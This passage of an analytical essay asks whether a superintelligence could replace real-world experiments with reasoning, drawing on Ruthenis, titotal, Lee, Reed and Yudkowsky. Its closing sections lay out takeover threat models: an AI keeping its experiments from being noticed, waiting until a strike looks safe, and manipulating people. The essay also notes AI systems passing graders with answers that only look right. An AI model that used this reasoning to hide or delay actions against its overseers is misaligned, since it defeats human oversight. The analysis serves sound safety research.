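However, the formula assumes that the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. This hardly matters for tic-tac-toe, which has fewer than 6,000 positions. The rules of Go also fit on a page, but nobody can find a strong opening just by reading them. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess from their rules, had to play millions of games against itself. These games were trials in a perfect model, so they brought no new information about the game, but the program needed them because it had no less computation-heavy way to work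 out what the rules implied. Ruthenis allows for such mental simulation. He claims that an agent with a correct model doesn't need trials in the world, and AlphaZero supports this.

He gives two reasons why practice seems indispensable. It is usually the easiest way to learn how an environment works, and humans apply habits much faster than they reason abstractly, so abstract reasoning is too slow to help in a fight. A superintelligent agent would by definition have more capacity for abstract reasoning, so he expects it to succeed at the first attempt in fields where it has never practised. He also points out that people have had some success in areas where failure is lethal, so they can't have learned by failing.

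### How an agent learns the structure

The argument assumes that the agent knows the environment's structure, and most of the replies to Ruthenis attack this premise. One reader objects that most advocates of practice see some use in theory but think people need some contact with reality, because they can know physical quantities only to a limited precision. The reader also notes that Ruthenis's essay names no major technology developed without trial and error.

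Ruthenis answers that engineers could, in principle, build a working rocket on the first try, without testing a full-size prototype. They could learn the relevant physics from small experiments, including some that don't involve rockets. He says people don't work this way because it would usually cost far too much. He also argues that if nobody can know a quantity precisely enough, nobody can build a technology that depends on it, whether by thought or by trial and error.

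Trials can refine a design that theory gets only roughly right, which the answer about precision overlooks. Suppose a valve must be set to within 0.1 percent, but the best theory predicts the correct setting only to within 5 percent. If each test shows whether the setting was too high or too low, an engineer can halve the remaining range each time and finish after about six tests. The valve is possible to build, but theory alone would probably not produce it on the first try.

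Another reader uses pinball to argue that intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments but cannot reduce it to zero. Chaos limits how many bounces anyone can predict, as Heninger calculated, but a real table also has fixed irregularities, such as dents and worn bumpers, that no photograph shows in full. An intelligent player could learn these without playing thousands of games, by rolling a ball across the table from several directions, filming the motion and calculating the rest.

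Ruthenis takes this as agreement, because the player gets its information from sensors and not from practising the game. But rolling a ball across the table is also a trial in the world. Both sides accept that an agent needs information about its environment and that practising the whole task is often a wasteful way to get it. They still disagree about how much of that information people have already recorded.

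### How much existing data can settle

If $D$ is everything on record, $H(E \mid D)$ is the uncertainty about $E$ that remains for an agent that has drawn every possible conclusion from $D$. Where this uncertainty is close to zero, experiments would add almost nothing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that one can learn much more from a given amount of data than people assume. In his short story *That Alien Message*, he writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame and actively consider it, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. This is less absurd than it sounds, because each bit of data can at best halve the number of equally likely hypotheses. So 1,000 well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis among $2^{1000}$, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

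A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that most of those bits say nothing about gravity. A camera with 400 megapixels reveals no more than a cheap one if the lens cap is on. Once 20 frames have shown that an apple falls with constant acceleration, the 21st adds very little. In Bayesian terms, data change the odds between two theories by the factor

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{theory 1})}{P(D \mid \text{theory 2})},$$

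which equals 1 if both theories predict the same images. The odds then stay where they were, however intelligent the observer is.

In Newton's theory, two apples attract each other, but no webcam can detect this. For apples of 0.1 kilograms placed half a metre apart, the force is about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, because of a mistake in dividing the force by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the gravitational force. If each ten-second clip measured an apple's position with a random error of a tenth of a millimetre, it would take more than five billion clips, or roughly 1,800 years of video, to average the error down to the size of the movement. Even then, if the air flow tends to push the apples together, averaging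 can't separate that effect from gravity.

The video also fits simpler theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might attract everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object, the Earth, that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from Mercury's orbit and from a shift of 1.75 arcseconds in starlight passing the Sun, which astronomers photographed during an eclipse. titotal adds that the apple and the grass in the essay's illustrations are computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity.

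This is a good objection to the claim that an agent could *establish* general relativity from a few frames, but a weaker one to the claim that it could *think of* the theory, which takes only computation. Einstein started from the observation that falling objects look the same in a gravitational field as in an accelerating spaceship. But an agent that has only thought of the right theory, along with countless wrong ones, can't yet base a plan on it. titotal also acknowledges that a real AI would have far more to work with than three frames. It could read the results of Cavendish's experiment and thousands of others, so the example is little evidence of what such an AI could do without new experiments.

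### AlphaFold and the cost of simulating matter

Ruthenis's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had worked on this problem for half a century, and AlphaFold largely solved it with existing data. Those data must therefore have contained enough information, which people had failed to extract. Ruthenis expects that existing data may also be enough to design nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machines, though he calls this an informal judgement.

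AlphaFold shows that a better learner can get much more out of the same data. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and researchers knew that it worked because they compared its predictions with newly measured structures. Laboratories could measure many proteins that already existed in nature. No comparable collection of working nanomachines exists, so an agent that wanted to design one would have to rely much more on general physics.

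Applying general physics takes a lot of computation. The equations that govern electrons are well known, but in an exact treatment the state of each electron depends on the state of all the others. If a computer divides space into ten points in each of three directions, it needs up to $10^{3N}$ numbers to describe $N$ electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and would need up to $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for a common one grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so if 100 electrons take a minute, 10,000 take almost two years. These approximations also introduce errors, and physicists need measurements to find out how large the errors are.

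One reader, replying to Ruthenis, argues that building and testing a small device would be easier than simulating it. The reader proposes measuring a library of small structures and predicting others from them, and also suggests that large quantum computers might eventually make simulation much less difficult. Exact simulation may not be necessary, since AlphaFold predicts protein structures without solving the equations for electrons. The difficulty of exact simulation therefore makes an agent more dependent on shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that a design is out of reach. A shortcut needs data from situations like the one it will be used in.

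Drug research is probably a better guide to the near future than either extreme. Programs already screen molecules for promising candidates, which lowers the failure rate, but most candidates still fail in tests. If one candidate in ten works, a company must test 22 independent candidates to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works. If better predictions raise the success rate to one in two, four candidates are enough. To have the same chance with a single candidate, the company would need predictions that are right nine times in ten, and it would still have to test that candidate to know whether it worked.

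### Practice in a simulator

An agent might make up for missing records by practising in a simulation. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy Lee responds to a reader who argued that the laws of physics, like the rules of chess, are fairly simple. On this view, a program could learn to act in the world by practising in simulations, as AlphaZero did with chess.

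Lee agrees that training in simulation works for some physical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then do it in reality, though with significant caveats. The simulation only had to be good enough for the skill to carry over. But while a chess game on a computer is real chess, driving in a simulator is a different and probably easier problem than driving on a road.

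By 2021, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Understanding AI reports that its cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, so the method achieved a lot. But the cars still got confused by unusual traffic patterns and had trouble following directions from police officers. These situations are hard to simulate because the simulator would have to predict what the officer will do. Waymo has kept improving its cars since then, so these weaknesses may have shrunk.

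The real miles keep the simulator accurate, because Waymo can compare the simulator's predictions with what happened. They also limit what it can contain. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles has an 82 percent chance of never occurring in 20 million. If the engineers had known about it, they could have included it about 200 times in their 20 billion simulated miles. If they didn't know about it and the simulator doesn't produce it by itself, it is a Big Surprise, in the terms used earlier, and the cars won't practise it.

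Lee makes a similar point about rockets. Nobody can simulate a whole rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide which details to leave out. A rocket can fail because fuel sloshes in its tank, because somebody ordered a part that can't withstand the heat, or because a step is missing from a checklist. Engineers who know about such a fault can add it to the simulator, but by then they can usually avoid it in the rocket too. Lee somewhat underrates how much a simulator can still help with faults that arise when known parts combine in unexpected ways. For example, engineers may understand how fuel sloshes and how the steering works without realising that the two will resonate. A trial in the simulator can reveal this because it follows from what they already know.

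Some plans also depend on facts that an agent can't deduce from general laws. Lee gives the example of an AI asked to plan an invasion of Taiwan. It would need to know where the defenders' troops are, what secret weapons they have, how good morale is, and whether the American public would support intervention. Nobody can hold practice invasions to collect data. War games would help, but they could not show how much their own assumptions differed from reality.

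### Data that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies this scepticism to a popular forecast that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, they will quickly improve one another inside a data centre until they surpass humans at everything. Reed doubts this because he thinks that nobody gets good at a task without practising it, and that for most tasks the necessary data don't exist. Programming is an exception because programmers put the work itself online. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps, so an AI could perfectly reproduce a president's biography without having learned how to become president.

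A common answer is that better learning algorithms will need less data. Reed replies that even a thousandfold improvement doesn't help if there is no relevant data. That is true, but the amount is probably never quite zero. Someone who has never run a restaurant has still eaten in restaurants, handled money and worked with other people, and will do much better than chance on the first day. Ruthenis and Reed disagree about how much of this general knowledge carries over to a new task, and neither measures it. Reed calls part of his claim a guess. One of his readers objects that a model's ability to generalise can improve suddenly during training, in which case the slow progress of recent years would be a poor guide to future progress.

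Reed's argument about measurement is stronger. AI systems working alone in a data centre would have to judge their progress by tests, and high test scores may not mean success in the world. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. It resembles the earlier problem of checkers that accept wrong answers, and a more intelligent system might be even better at finding answers that only look right. If programming tests have this weakness, tests for running a company are likely to have it too.

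Reed also argues that some data can't be simulated because they come into existence only through trade. He credits this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, though others have traced it to Ludwig von Mises. For example, what buyers will pay for a new product depends on the preferences of millions of people, which they reveal by buying or not buying. An agent can't observe such data in advance, but it may still be able to predict them, just as people can predict tomorrow's sunrise. How well it can do so depends on how regularly people behave. A shop that has sold a hundred kinds of bread can probably forecast sales of the next one better than a company can forecast sales of something entirely new.

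An agent might instead leave the data centre with a very good method for learning on the job. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Even if they could, the agent would still learn from trials in the world, so the only question is how much experience it would need. Reed still expects superintelligence to come, but more slowly, as companies use AI systems throughout the economy and collect the results.

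### Fallible but far ahead of humans

This suggests that a very capable agent would still make mistakes, at least on plans unlike anything on record. It might even make them about as often as less capable agents do, if the tasks it attempts grow as fast as its abilities. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours completes half of the tasks that take people 16 hours. If its horizon grows to 160 hours, and its failure rate is constant per minute of human working time, it completes 93 percent of the 16-hour tasks but only half of the 160-hour tasks that its owners may now give it.

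But an agent doesn't have to be infallible to outperform humans. Chess ratings illustrate this, because the expected score of a player rated $D$ points above an opponent is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

Suppose an engine is rated 3,600, a champion 2,800 and an amateur 2,000. The champion scores only 1 percent against the engine, so the champion must make many errors. But the amateur can rarely exploit those errors, and so also scores only 1 percent against the champion.

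Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits prediction, but they don't deny that a superintelligence could do far better than people at many tasks. They describe two kinds of task with little room for improvement: those so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, and those so hard that nobody can do them well. One commenter complains that their essay confuses what a superintelligence can't do with how it would compare with humans. For example, proving that nobody can predict the weather a year ahead doesn't help determine who would win a conflict between humans and a superintelligence, since neither side could make that prediction.

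Human behaviour may also be partly unpredictable, which Heninger and Johnson suggest could make people harder to manipulate. A commenter replies that ordinary people manipulate one another all the time without predicting every thought. Another commenter says that even a much more intelligent manipulator could be limited, because targets who keep observing and correcting can cancel a subtle intervention with far less intelligence than it took to plan, unless the manipulator intervenes repeatedly. An agent able to stay in constant contact with its targets would therefore have a considerable advantage over one that had to start a plan and then withdraw.

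The Elo comparison also relies on the champion having played chess before. For a plan that no one has tried, the size of the agent's lead depends on how much of its skill carries over, which is what Ruthenis and Reed disagree about. The lead could be large in computer hacking, where there are plenty of records and an attempt takes seconds, and much smaller in a new branch of biology where each experiment takes months.

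### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's best-known statement about trial and error is about humans aligning a powerful AI, meaning making it pursue the goals they intend. In a list of dangers published by MIRI, he writes that they will have to succeed on "the first critical try". He thinks ordinary science could overcome every difficulty on his list with 100 years and unlimited retries, so he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible in principle. But a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would be a trap, from which there is no recovery.

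Someone can consistently believe that people need retries and that an AI would not, if the AI is a sufficiently better thinker. Both beliefs rest on the premise that a capable enough mind can replace trials with thought. Ruthenis applies this premise to people as well, arguing that if they can predict how a superintelligence would behave without having built one, they should also be able to solve the alignment problem before they build one.

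One commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* thinks this debate is largely beside the point. According to the commenter, people who favour learning by trial expect that humans will first have to align systems only slightly more capable than themselves, and that failures with those systems will be survivable and instructive. They aren't relying on an AI's need for slow experiments to provide safety. Whether they are right depends on how similar the later systems are to the earlier ones. Another comment on the essay describes a case in which every AI is under control until one becomes more capable than humans, and the misalignment shows only then, so all the earlier trials would have succeeded without revealing it.

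An AI that planned to act against people would face a critical try of its own. If people noticed a failed attempt in time, they could shut it down or retrain it, so it would not get to use what it had learned. Testing parts of the plan in advance would lower the risk of failure but might draw attention.

### Slower, more visible, safer?

People draw three conclusions from the claim that a superintelligence would need experiments: the experiments would slow it down, they would make it visible, and its mistakes would make it safer. Each conclusion needs its own argument, and some are much better supported than others.

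Delay is the best-supported limit. If a share $f$ of a research programme's time goes to waiting for results that thought can't replace, then even infinitely fast thinking can make the programme at most $1/f$ times faster. One reader of Ruthenis's essay contrasts an AI that compresses 500 years of research into five weeks with one that takes 50 years. The slower case corresponds to $f = 10$ percent, while the faster one requires $f$ to be below about one part in 5,000. Reed reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to bring about 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade, which would correspond to an $f$ of 10 to 20 percent if waiting were the only limit. An agent can reduce $f$ by choosing its experiments well and running many at once, but it still has to wait when one experiment depends on the results of another. The delay will vary widely between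 fields, since a software test may take a second and a study of ageing may take years.

Whether anyone notices an agent's experiments depends on whether people are watching and would recognise what they saw. If each experiment had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting someone, a hundred experiments would have a 63 percent chance of doing so, but ten would have only a 10 percent chance, so an agent that needs fewer experiments is also harder to notice. Ruthenis's rocket example raises a further problem, because somebody watching for rocket tests would miss any experiments that taught the agent what it needed without looking like rocket tests. In the future that Reed describes, companies would supply the experience voluntarily by employing the AI. Everyone could see it at work, and few would have a reason to worry. Even observers who notice something suspicious must still be able and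 willing to stop it.

The conclusion that mistakes would make the agent safer has the weakest support. A mistake can spoil a harmful plan, but the agent may be able to try again. A plan that works only one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Mistakes can also make well-intentioned plans dangerous. An agent trying to cure a disease may handle a virus whose behaviour it has predicted wrongly, which would put people in danger. More powerful technology increases the damage such an error can do, and people may not understand the experiment well enough to foresee the error.

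A fallible agent may also know that it is fallible and postpone a risky plan until it has better information. Years without an incident would then be weak evidence of safety, because an agent that was waiting would look harmless. Meanwhile, people might trust such agents with bank accounts, laboratories and factories, so later attempts would need fewer steps and a mistake would do more harm.
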